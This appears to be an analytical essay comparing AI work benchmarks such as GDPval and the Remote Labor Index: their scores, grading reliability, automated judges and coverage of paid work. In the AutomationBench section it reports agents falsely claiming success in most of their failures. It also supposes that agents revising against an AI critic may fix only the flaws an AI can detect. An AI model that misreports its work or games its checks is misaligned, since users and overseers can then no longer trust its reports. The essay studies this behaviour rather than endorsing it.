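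The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and joined voice-overs to intro music. Manus made two Halloween advertisements with a coupon code from a client's recipe photographs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed an interactive data visualization that required only code. Several agents had an image generator and a speech generator, so a single tool could produce much of what some projects required, while the apartment project needed many steps and many files that matched each other.

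### Checking the evaluators

The Remote Labor Index reports that evaluators agreed with one another on 94.4% of verdicts about whether the AI had completed a project. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because people who reject nearly everything will usually agree. If two evaluators each accepted a random 2.5% of projects, both would reject 95.06% of them (0.975²) and both would accept 0.06% (0.025²), so they would agree about 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than the real evaluators did.

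The evaluators may still have agreed more often than they would by chance. Two people who each accept 2.5% of projects can disagree on at most 5%, so if agreement was 94.4%, individual evaluators must have accepted somewhat more than 2.5%. Suppose two evaluators both accept the same 2.5% of projects, and each accepts another 2.8% that the other rejects. They then agree 94.4% of the time, compared with about 90% by chance. But when one of them accepts a project, the other does so only 47% of the time. The evaluators could therefore have had high overall agreement while often disagreeing about the successes, which are what the score counts.

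Mazeika and colleagues guarded against this by using a majority vote, which reduced the influence of any one evaluator, and by rechecking every deliverable that had passed. Two of the researchers also looked for wrongly rejected work by evaluating one AI deliverable from each of 50 random projects, and found none.

From this sample, the researchers concluded with 95% confidence that evaluators wrongly rejected at most 5.8% of deliverables. If Manus, which had the best launch score, had lost 5.8% of the projects to mistaken rejections, its true automation rate would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%. The sample makes a much larger error unlikely but is too small to confirm that the launch scores were accurate to within a few points.

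### The July 2026 update

Scores rose slowly in the first months after launch. GPT-5.2 completed 2.5% of projects, Gemini 3 Pro completed 1.25%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.75%. The best result before July was 4.17%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Cowork scaffold. The Center for AI Safety then reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Early coverage, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* preserves an extract from the Center's original post that gives the same score. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had finished only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty,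 according to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026).

The numbers fit this explanation. Thirty-five successes in 218 projects is 16.1%, and 38 in 240 is 15.8%. The Center apparently tested the remaining 22 projects later, and Fable 5 completed three of them. If it had failed all 22, it would have scored 14.6%, a score still well above Opus 4.8's.

With 240 projects, chance noticeably affects the scores. If the projects are a random sample of similar work, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/240), where p is the automation rate. For Fable 5 the margin is 4.6 percentage points, so its rate on a much larger set of such projects could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 20%. Chance is unlikely to explain its lead over Opus 4.8, but it could easily explain the two-point difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

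The models' work still had flaws that an ordinary viewer might miss. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, a pointed oval. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. In an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, the newer models moved the graphics more smoothly and matched them better to the voice-over, but Fable 5's version still would not have satisfied a client.

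### More time, better tools and a critic

The agents tested in July worked under much better conditions than those tested at launch. The earlier computer-use scaffold had a default limit of one hour, while the July agents had up to 24 hours for each project. They worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound, and could use a powerful graphics processor when needed. The Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding scaffolds, and added a tool for controlling the screen and mouse.

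A second agent acted as a critic. It opened the first agent's files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work, and the two repeated this until the critic approved it or the money ran out. This should reduce the incomplete deliverables and broken files that were common at launch. The Center said the critic improved results but did not say by how much.

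At launch, an attempt cost $2.34 on average and could not exceed $30. In July, the limit was $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5. The Center set a higher limit for Fable 5 because that model costs more per unit of text, and it wanted most projects to finish before reaching the limit. So the higher limit did not necessarily give Fable 5 an advantage. But $150 is three-quarters of the median price of a human-made project, so the cost of an attempt has become important. The July update reports only automation rates, not dollars earned or autoflation.

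The Center did not report how a launch model would score in the new setup, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% came from better models and how much from better conditions. Both probably contributed. The distinction may not matter to someone who wants to know what AI can now do for a client, since the client can buy a better scaffold along with a better model. A single rerun of GPT-5 under the July conditions would be very useful for measuring the pace of model progress.

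### An automated judge that accepted too much

Better models also make the test more expensive to score, because evaluators have to look harder for flaws. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers used four earlier agents to adjust the judge's acceptance threshold until it accepted about 3% of their work, close to the 3.3% that human evaluators had accepted.

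The judge then evaluated two models that it had not seen before. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects (43), while people accepted 6.25% (15). People had therefore rejected at least 28 of the 43 projects that the judge accepted, or almost two-thirds. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.33%.

The researchers attribute the errors to the judge's poor use of professional software. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes in it, and current agents are weak at this kind of work.

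The critic may also have contributed, because an agent that revises its work until an AI critic accepts it may learn to fix the problems an AI can detect and leave those that only a person would see. An automated judge would then be especially likely to approve the result. The Center did not test this, but could by comparing the judge's errors on work made with and without the critic.

The same weakness could limit how much the critic helps. If the critic is as lenient as the judge, it will often stop the first agent while the work still has serious flaws.

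Despite these errors, the judge's ranking of the models was close to the ranking from human scores. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. The judge is therefore useful for quickly checking whether a new model is better than an old one, but it can't be used to estimate how many projects the new model would complete to a client's satisfaction.

### Longer projects were not harder

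Some researchers summarize a model's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task it can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. This assumes that work which takes people longer is harder for AI. GDPval's results fit that assumption, since win rates fell as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased.

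The Center's explanation is that the kind of work matters more than its length. A skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but models still can't do it reliably. A digital illustration may take a person many hours and a model a few minutes. When a test mixes such different kinds of work, a project's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Longer projects might still be harder within one field, such as architecture.

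The evidence can't rule out a modest effect of project length on success, because only about 200 projects have a recorded working time. If these were split into four equal groups, Fable 5's score in each would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Its true success rate could fall from 20% on the shortest projects to 12% on the longest, and the results might still show no clear decline. A steep drop, such as from 40% to almost nothing, would be easy to see.

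### Scores since July

By October 2026, Scale Labs listed three models above Fable 5. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were nearly tied at about 21%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, almost twice either score. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes that score from Anthropic's published comparisons. The margins of error in the table use the same formula as for Fable 5.

| Model | Score published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Margin of error |
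|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | ±3.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | ±3.5 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | ±4.6 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By October 2026 | 17.9% | 43 | ±4.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 20.8% | 50 | ±5.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | By October 2026 | 21.3% | 51 | ±5.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | ±6.2 points |

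The rise to 41.3% is far too large to be sampling error. Hinchcliffe does not give the scaffold or the budget behind it, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a lower price than for Fable 5.1, so a fixed budget would pay for more rounds of revision, which may have contributed to the rise.

Human verdicts also get harder to check as scores rise. At launch, the researchers had to recheck at most six successes per agent, and many of the failures had obvious errors. Fable 5.2 has about 99 successes, and its failures are probably less obvious. Mazeika and colleagues predicted that evaluators would agree less often as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. A new agreement figure would be more informative than the original one. If two evaluators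 each accepted 41% of projects at random, they would agree only about half the time, so agreement near 94% would be strong evidence that they could tell good work from bad.

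## Why the same models score high on one test and low on the other

Every model with published scores on both tests did far better on GDPval. OpenAI's models give three pairs.

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | Remote Labor Index | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% | 15 |

The pairs stop at GPT-5.5 because OpenAI gave no win-or-tie rates when it announced its next flagship models. Other developers' models show the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% on GDPval, while Opus 4.6 and 4.8, the versions just before and after it, completed 4.2% and 8.3% of Remote Labor Index projects.

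GPT-5.2's two scores come from different reasoning settings. Brand and Burnham note that its GDPval score came from the highest setting, whereas Scale Labs lists only medium and default settings for the Remote Labor Index. This probably made little difference, since the model completed only one more project on medium than on default.

Progress is also hard to see in scores near zero, and easier to see in the odds, the number of successes per failure. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the odds rose about ninefold on GDPval and about fourfold on the Remote Labor Index, though the second figure is rough because GPT-5 had only four successes. The models got better at both kinds of work, but the Remote Labor Index projects were much harder to pass. There are at least five possible reasons.

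### The kind of output

A GDPval deliverable is usually a document, and at least three-quarters of the gold tasks require at most one file. The Remote Labor Index has far more video, sound and 3D models, partly because evaluators needed to be able to see or hear the result in a web browser. Its files come in 72 types, according to 新智元.

The choice of projects also lowered scores on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. If writing had made up a fifth of the test and GPT-5 had completed 39% of it, GPT-5 would have scored about 9% instead of 1.7%, which would have closed only a fifth of the gap between its scores on the two tests.

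If documents are easy for AI and other media are hard, models should complete the Remote Labor Index's document projects about as often as they match experts on GDPval. Nine of the index's 23 categories consist mainly of documents or data, including market research, translation and contract law. If GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the projects in these nine categories and failed all the others, its 15 successes would mean that the nine categories contained only about 18 projects, or about two each. That is possible, but many of the early successes were in sound and images, which should be hard if this explanation is right. Success rates for each category would test the explanation much better than this arithmetic does.

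The number of files that have to fit together may matter more than the medium. The apartment project requires at least 25 files, and one bad file can spoil the whole delivery. If an agent got each file right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 25 right 28% of the time. At 90% per file, that falls to 7%. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows how an agent that is good at single files can fail most large projects.

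Recent scores also suggest that the Remote Labor Index depends on skills that tests of office work don't measure much. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scores 66.1% on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, up from 61.5% for Fable 5.1. Its Remote Labor Index score more than doubled, and its score for reading charts without tools rose from 44.8% to 73.4%. Better vision would help an agent check a floor plan or a 3D model. But it can't be enough, because GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on the same chart test and completed only 20.8% of the Remote Labor Index projects.

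### Length

Remote Labor Index projects take people longer than GDPval's gold tasks, with a median of 11.5 hours against five, but length is not the main cause of the gap in scores. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer, so models must fail about as often on short projects as on long ones. If GPT-5.5 completed roughly 6% of projects at every length, it did far worse on those that take a professional less than five hours than it did on GDPval, where half the tasks are that short and it won or tied 85% of comparisons.

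Comparing hours also overstates how much bigger the freelance projects are. The median GDPval gold task is worth $175 by OpenAI's estimate, and the median Remote Labor Index project cost $200. On average, an hour of work is worth about $42 in GDPval and $22 in the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham concluded from the public projects that multimedia work has many fiddly details that take people time. A set of earbud animations took 60 hours, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" took 30. Software may do some of that work quickly, which would help explain why project length predicts so little.

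Length could still matter among similar tasks. A 20-page report has more places for an error than a two-page one, which may be why GDPval win rates fall as tasks take longer. But length can't explain a gap this large between the two tests.

### The standard of judgment

The grading instructions don't clearly show that the Remote Labor Index, which is based on a client's acceptance, has a stricter standard than GDPval, which is based on an expert's preference. Both tests count ties as successes. On the Remote Labor Index, work fails if it meets the brief less well than the freelancer's or is of significantly lower quality. Work that meets the brief equally well but looks slightly worse can therefore pass, while a GDPval grader would count it as a loss.

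Scoring GDPval by whether the work is acceptable might widen the gap between the two tests. The severity ratings that Patwardhan and colleagues collected suggest that about 82% of GPT-5's GDPval deliverables were at least acceptable, about twice its win-or-tie rate. Counting ties as successes doesn't explain the gap either, since GPT-5's clear wins alone came to 35.5%.

The Remote Labor Index's evaluators may have rejected some work that a blind grader would have passed. Unlike GDPval's graders, they knew which version was the AI's, and their training covered common AI mistakes, such as unreadable text in images and ordinary pictures where the client had asked for editable vector graphics. But this bias would have to be enormous to turn a score like 85% into 6%, and many of the failures at the index's launch were too crude to be close calls.

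Brand and Burnham raise a different concern, that GDPval's graders may have judged superficial qualities instead of thinking like a customer with money at stake. Some of GPT-5's wins may have been attractive documents that a careful employer would send back. Epoch AI's test of six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work shows how far two standards can diverge (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some models met about two-thirds of the grading criteria, but none met Hong's standard for an employee. However, those criteria give partial credit for each task and GDPval does not, so a similar gap is less likely to explain GDPval's high scores.

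### Where the tasks come from

Experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the test, while most Remote Labor Index projects were real commissions, which Brand and Burnham think makes them more realistic. A professional writing a task for a test might leave out the awkward details that make real work hard, which would make GDPval easier for models.

But both tests required clear and complete instructions, which removed much of that awkwardness. Expert-written tasks can also be hard. Experts wrote APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work from the company Mercor, and the best model in February 2026 scored only 30% on it. Mercor had revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the rules for choosing tasks matter more than who wrote them.

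The two tests have different rules for selecting tasks, which helps explain the gap in scores. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index includes many projects that professionals would do in specialized design programs, and it leaves out much of the writing that suits AI. GDPval therefore has a larger share of work that models do well.

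Some GDPval tasks have also become easier over time. About 5% are set in a period that has since passed, such as one asking for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model with web access can look up what happened. Even if every such task turned from a loss into a win, the score would rise by only about five points.

### Time, tools and software

The first Remote Labor Index runs may have understated what the models could do. Brand and Burnham report that agents had one hour per project and little relevant software installed. The test computers ran Linux, so agents had to use weaker substitutes for programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360. The command-line scaffold also strongly encouraged agents to use particular media generators. An agent that followed this advice scored lower because it made its videos with Google's Veo 3, which often garbled written text.

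The Remote Labor Index then added software and extended the time limit. Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only about 4% of projects under these improved conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 2.1% under the old ones, so a better setup and a stronger model together added about four completed projects.

GPT-5.5's results are the best evidence that poor test conditions don't explain the gap between the tests. The July 2026 runs gave it extra time, professional software and a critic, but it still completed only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects, compared with a score of 84.9% on GDPval.

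The better test setup introduced in July could still explain part of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores. Opus 4.6 held the record of 4.2% before the change, and Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 8.3% and 15.8% after it. If Opus 4.8 is at least as good as Opus 4.6, and the new setup helped Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 equally, then the setup accounts for at most about 4 of the 11.6 points gained from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. In relative terms, the score roughly doubled twice, and the setup could explain at most the first doubling.

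The second doubling happened with the same scaffold and time limit. Fable 5 had a larger budget than Opus 4.8, but mainly because it costs more to run. Fable 5 may also have made better use of the new tools, in which case both the model and the setup contributed to the gain.

It is harder to say what caused the jump from Fable 5.1's 17.9% to Fable 5.2's 41.3%, which Anthropic labels a high-effort result. Even if better conditions had doubled the score again, the most they could have done in July, Fable 5.1 would have reached only about 36%. It therefore seems likely that a substantial part of the jump came from the model.

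### Would high scores replace professions?

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents to see what high scores would mean for workers. Scores have since risen a great deal. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a best result of 75.5% for APEX-Agents, although on a revised version of the test.

| Test | Typical work | Information supplied | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 | Best later score |
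|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Research and writing | Only what is needed | 7 hours | 74% | 84.9% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | Much more than is needed | 2 hours | 30% | 75.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | Design, video and other media | Only what is needed | 29 hours | 4% | 41.3% |

Brand and Burnham expected AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three tests rose. But they argued that even very high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions, because each test task comes as one fixed request, without the follow-up questions and company policies that surround real work. They expected people to do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, handing tasks to AI and checking the results, as has already happened with programmers who use coding agents.

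The best argument against this conclusion concerns freelancers, whose clients already write the brief and check the result. If AI delivers acceptable work, the freelancer loses the entire commission and can't shift to delegating and checking, because the client already does both. Brand and Burnham note that freelance projects come with less context than office work, so their main reason for caution is weakest for the kind of work that the Remote Labor Index measures.

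Mazeika and colleagues argue more broadly that an AI that could do all of today's remote work, without having been trained narrowly for it, would probably have general skills that let it learn new jobs too. Electronic calculators, by contrast, replaced human calculators, who could retrain for jobs that the machines couldn't do. Planning and checking are also done at a computer, so there is no obvious reason why AI couldn't learn to do them. The critic in the July runs already did some of the checking, though not very reliably.

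For salaried staff, though, the evidence since February mostly favors Brand and Burnham. Hong and colleagues had models gather context and use tools as Epoch's employees do, and even the newest models fell short. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But that definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Freelancers may therefore lose commissions to high-scoring models well before office workers lose their jobs.

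### Grading the same work both ways

An experiment could separate the explanations by grading the same work under both standards. One model, such as GPT-5.5, would do every GDPval gold task and every Remote Labor Index project with the same tools and time limit. One group of experts would compare each result with a professional's without knowing which was which. Another group would decide whether a client would accept the model's result.

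If GPT-5.5 won or tied most of the blind comparisons on the freelance projects, the standard of judgment would be a major cause of the gap. If it still won or tied only about 6%, the projects themselves would have to be the cause. Researchers could then compare results by file type and by length, and repeat some projects under the launch conditions to measure the effect of better tools. Testing the effect of the tasks' source would take more work, because experts would have to write new tasks in the same fields as the real commissions.

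The Remote Labor Index team could do half of this alone, since it already has both the AI's files and the freelancers'. Grading one model would take about 720 hours, assuming three graders per project and an hour per comparison. That is less than half the hours OpenAI spent on each model at GDPval's launch.

Neither test's paper reports such an experiment, nor does the Center for AI Safety's July update. The closest is OpenAI's second look at GPT-5's work, which covered only its losses on GDPval. Blind comparisons would probably raise GPT-5.5's score on the freelance projects a little, because some graders would miss problems like the misshapen 3D model behind its bathroom picture. But so many files were missing, broken or inconsistent in earlier runs that a change of standard alone is unlikely to bring the score near 85%.

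## How much of paid work the tests cover

A sample of work is representative if a model's score on it is close to the score it would get on all the work of interest. No test can include every paid task in the economy, so test makers choose the occupations, the tasks from each, and the conditions under which the model does them. Any of these choices can make the sample unrepresentative. For example, a test might leave out accountants, include only their spreadsheets, or give the model figures that someone has already collected.

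### How GDPval chose its occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Together these make up about 76% of GDP. The largest is real estate (13.8%) and the smallest is information (5.4%), which includes publishing and film. Construction, transportation and education are not among the nine, so GDPval does not cover schoolteachers' work.

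GDPval then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. From each sector, it took the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Total wages are the number of workers times their average pay, so a common job can outrank a better-paid one. US customer service representatives earn a total of $124 billion a year, while personal financial advisors earn $43 billion. Retail trade supplied only four occupations, so GDPval has 44 instead of 45.

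Patwardhan and colleagues counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. GPT-4o labeled each task as digital or non-digital. The results fit an established economic measure of cognitive and manual work, so the method seems reasonable on the whole. Some results are surprising, though. For example, registered nurses passed, although much of nursing is physical care. An occupation could also pass with 40% of its weighted tasks non-digital.

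GDPval gives every occupation the same number of tasks, however much its workers earn. The largest occupations therefore make up a much smaller share of the score than of total wages.

| Occupations | Total wages | Share of all 44 occupations' wages | Share of gold tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers, registered nurses, software developers | $1,039 billion | 35% | 7% |
| The five real estate occupations, including concierges | $62 billion | 2% | 11% |

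Weighting occupations by wages could change a model's GDPval score a lot. Suppose a model won or tied half the comparisons in 41 occupations and none in the three largest. Its average score across the 44 occupations would be 47%, but its wage-weighted score would be 33%. OpenAI could calculate wage-weighted scores from its existing results, but they would be noisy because only 15 tasks would determine a third of each score.

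### What the $3 trillion includes

The $3 trillion is what people in the 44 occupations earn for all their work, and GDPval tests a small part of that work. Patwardhan and colleagues count 1,470 O*NET tasks, presumably those of the selected occupations, since the whole database has nearly 19,000. The gold subset covers 208 of them, or 14%. Coverage is much higher for O*NET's broader categories, at 26 of 41 general work activities and 25 of 35 skills. But a single request can count toward an activity as broad as getting information, which nearly every office job involves.

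Some O*NET tasks fill most of a worker's week and others come up once a year, so 14% of $3 trillion, about $420 billion, is not a valid estimate of the value of the work tested. The full set of 1,320 GDPval tasks probably also covers more O*NET tasks than the gold subset does.

A test that covers a small share of paid work can still be informative, but only if its tasks are chosen more or less at random, like the voters in a poll. GDPval instead uses work that can be handed over as a clear request with all the necessary files. It leaves out physical work and anything that requires personal information, proprietary software, communication between people or extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that nobody has written down). For example, it could include preparing a tax schedule, but not the phone call in which an accountant learns about a client's undocumented loan.

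Experts rated the gold tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for representativeness, so the tasks are probably typical of the work they sample. The rating does not cover work that the sample leaves out.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 227 financial analysts, management consultants and lawyers about how they spend their time. On average, they reported spending 47% of it on core professional activities. The rest went to meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. If that average holds for lawyers, a test that perfectly represented their core work would cover roughly $64 billion of the $137 billion that US lawyers earn.

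The other 53% might also be automated. AI can do some administration, and many meetings only coordinate the people doing the core work, so a firm that needed fewer of those people would also need fewer meetings. The respondents were experienced professionals from the talent marketplace run by Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents. An inventory clerk's week may look very different.

### What the Remote Labor Index left out

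The Remote Labor Index instead samples freelance projects that clients buy online. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories of work. The main text of their paper gives the number they kept as 43, but an appendix gives it as 45, and the appendix's list of 18 excluded categories would leave 46.

| Reason for leaving work out | Example |
|---|---|
| It requires physical labor | Local photography |
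| It requires dealing with the client | Tutoring |
| It requires a team | Project management |
| It has no fixed end | Long-term contractor roles |
| It requires access to the client's live systems | Testing a client's website |
| Its results take time to appear | Search engine optimization |
| Evaluators can't easily judge it in a web browser | Back-end and desktop software development |
| AI can already do many of the projects | Content writing |
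| It involves private information | Most legal work |

The final test has only 23 categories. Accounting and bookkeeping, financial planning, virtual assistance, information security and civil engineering are all missing, although none is among the 18 exclusions. A small firm's annual accounts would be a natural freelance project, but the test has no category for them. Mazeika and colleagues advertised for past projects in every eligible category, so such gaps must have arisen later, either because freelancers offered nothing suitable or because the researchers rejected what they offered.

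Leaving out back-end programming and content writing probably lowered the scores. Leaving out teamwork and client contact probably raised them, because an agent that can't reliably finish a fully described project would probably do worse if it had to find out what the client wanted. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

The mix of projects also differs from the market's. Mazeika and colleagues compared their test with Upwork by sorting Upwork's category names into software, research and writing, and everything else. This counts a category with thousands of jobs the same as one with a few, and they note that actual jobs are more concentrated in software. Weighting the test by number of jobs would give software a larger share and would probably raise the scores. The test matches the market better on project length. They checked 275 jobs by 60 randomly chosen freelancers and found completion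 times similar to the test's.

Brand and Burnham conclude that both tests' names overstate what they cover, because there is far more remote labor than the Remote Labor Index represents and there are many more sources of GDP than GDPval captures. They still consider both tests useful as measures of a narrow slice of the relevant jobs.

### Tests that fill some of the gaps

Three newer tests add work or conditions that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index lack. APEX-Agents puts the agent in a cluttered company file system. Agents' Last Exam, from a team led by the University of California, Berkeley, covers more fields and more specialist software. AutomationBench, from the workflow software company Zapier, spreads the necessary information across many business programs. None of them uses human graders, so they are much cheaper to run.

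| Test | Tasks | Grading | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 480 | An AI judge checks that the work meets every requirement | 75.5%, on a revised version |
| Agents' Last Exam | 122 public tasks in the latest version | Mostly scripts, which compare the result with an expert's | 45.9% |
| AutomationBench | 657 private tasks | Scripts check the company's records afterward | 43% to 68%, depending on the business function |

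Vidgen and colleagues created the file systems for APEX-Agents by putting bankers, consultants and lawyers into teams that spent five to ten days on an invented client project. The teams sent emails, did research and made spreadsheets and slides, while one expert played the client. This produced 33 "worlds" with an average of 166 files each. One task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, and the agent has to take the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a separate financial file.

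The tasks are fairly small. For 422 of the 480, the agent only has to write a message, and experts who tried a sample of 96 tasks needed 1.4 hours on average. The clutter makes them more like office work than GDPval's tidy requests are, although Brand and Burnham say they can't tell how realistic it is.

The APEX-Agents judge agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 individual requirements. OpenAI's automated judge for GDPval agreed with experts only 66% of the time, probably because deciding which of two documents is better is harder than checking a figure.

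The best model at launch, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks on an average attempt, but passed 13.4% on all eight attempts. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. An employer who can't tell the good attempts from the bad would gain little from the repeated attempts.

Mercor's latest top score of 75.5% is not directly comparable with the launch score. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) explains that the public leaderboard uses maximum reasoning and the newest set of tools, which gained two sources of financial data in July. Some of the rise may therefore come from more favorable test conditions.

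In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) set out to cover every field of work that people do mainly on computers. They used US occupational classifications to define 55 such fields and collected projects that had taken experts days or weeks. By their count, GDPval covers 16 of the 55 fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. MMLU covers 26 by the same count, although it is an exam-style test, so the number of fields a test covers doesn't show whether it includes realistic work.

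Sun and colleagues' 1,490 tasks cover many fields, but only the work in each that has a checkable result, which excludes a lot of original design and advice. For example, the team accepts a request to reproduce an existing game, because a script can compare the maps and characters, but rejects a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because there is no correct result to compare it with. At publication, 323 of the tasks were still awaiting a quality check.

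Some fields also have few tasks. Snorkel AI, one of the test's funders, has a leaderboard called *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* that lists 19 of the 122 tasks under business and finance but only two under law.

AutomationBench tests whether an agent can find instructions that aren't in the request. A single task may involve customer records, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging program (Shepard and Salimans, *AutomationBench*, 2026). Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which the agent must mark a sale as won and notify the right team. Three customers have nearly identical names, the spreadsheets contain outdated exchange rates, and the rules about whom to notify are in an old email. The agent fails if it updates the wrong customer or emails a team that shouldn't get the notice.

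The best result in each field ranges from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. These results come from different models, so no single model's overall score can be much above 58%. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes another leaderboard that scores agents on the same private tasks by the share of objectives they meet without breaking any rules. Its scores give partial credit, so they are not comparable with Zapier's.

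Zapier also found that agents often reported success when they had failed. In one analysis, Anthropic's Opus did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. A company that used such an agent would need another way to check its work.

Zapier chose the six business functions in AutomationBench from the most common uses among its customers, according to its *Introducing AutomationBench*. Those customers already pay Zapier to automate such workflows, so in some cases AI would replace older software instead of people.

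Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, which tests agents on producing deliverables for long business workflows. Anthropic reported 66.1% for Fable 5.2. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't easily judge which jobs the test represents.

In APEX-Agents, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench, an agent gets one request and works alone until it stops. Like GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, these tests leave out conversations. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. That is valuable in an employee, but it can't earn credit on these tests because nobody answers the questions.

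### Two different scores on Agents' Last Exam

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6% on Agents' Last Exam. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues reported 24.0% for GPT-5.5, the best result in their paper. OpenAI's figures and the paper's measure different things, so they don't show that scores more than doubled within months.

The 24.0% is a full-pass rate, the share of tasks for which the agent got full credit. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the center that co-leads the test, says GPT-5.6 Sol's 53.6 is an average score, which includes partial credit. Its full-pass rate was 30.6%. OpenAI's table doesn't label its measure, but Astra's 59.3% is almost certainly an average score too, because an earlier Snorkel AI leaderboard listed Astra's pass rate as 34.2%.

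| Model | Full-pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | About 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% |

The average for GPT-5.5 is an estimate from its results on the test's three levels of difficulty, which share a few tasks. Astra scored a little over 40% higher than GPT-5.5 on both measures. The full-pass rate is the better guide to whether AI can replace labor, since a client can't use a circuit board missing half its connections. Partial credit is more relevant if a person will finish the work.

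The latest version of the test makes comparisons over time harder still. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with a full-pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%. Astra's pass rate is 42.6% on this version and 34.2% on the earlier leaderboard, so part of the apparent progress since June probably comes from the change of tasks. Because the test has 122 tasks, the margin of error on Carbon's pass rate is about nine percentage points either way, which is larger than its lead over the next several models.

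### Should a test follow GDP?

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that tests shouldn't try to cover the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mostly from a few sectors where the most capable AI brings a high return, so they think it is a mistake to choose a test's fields by their share of GDP or from a list of occupations. In a later article, Kan and colleagues add that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. For example, a golf club may need only a competent booking manual, while a chip company could earn millions from a slightly better design.

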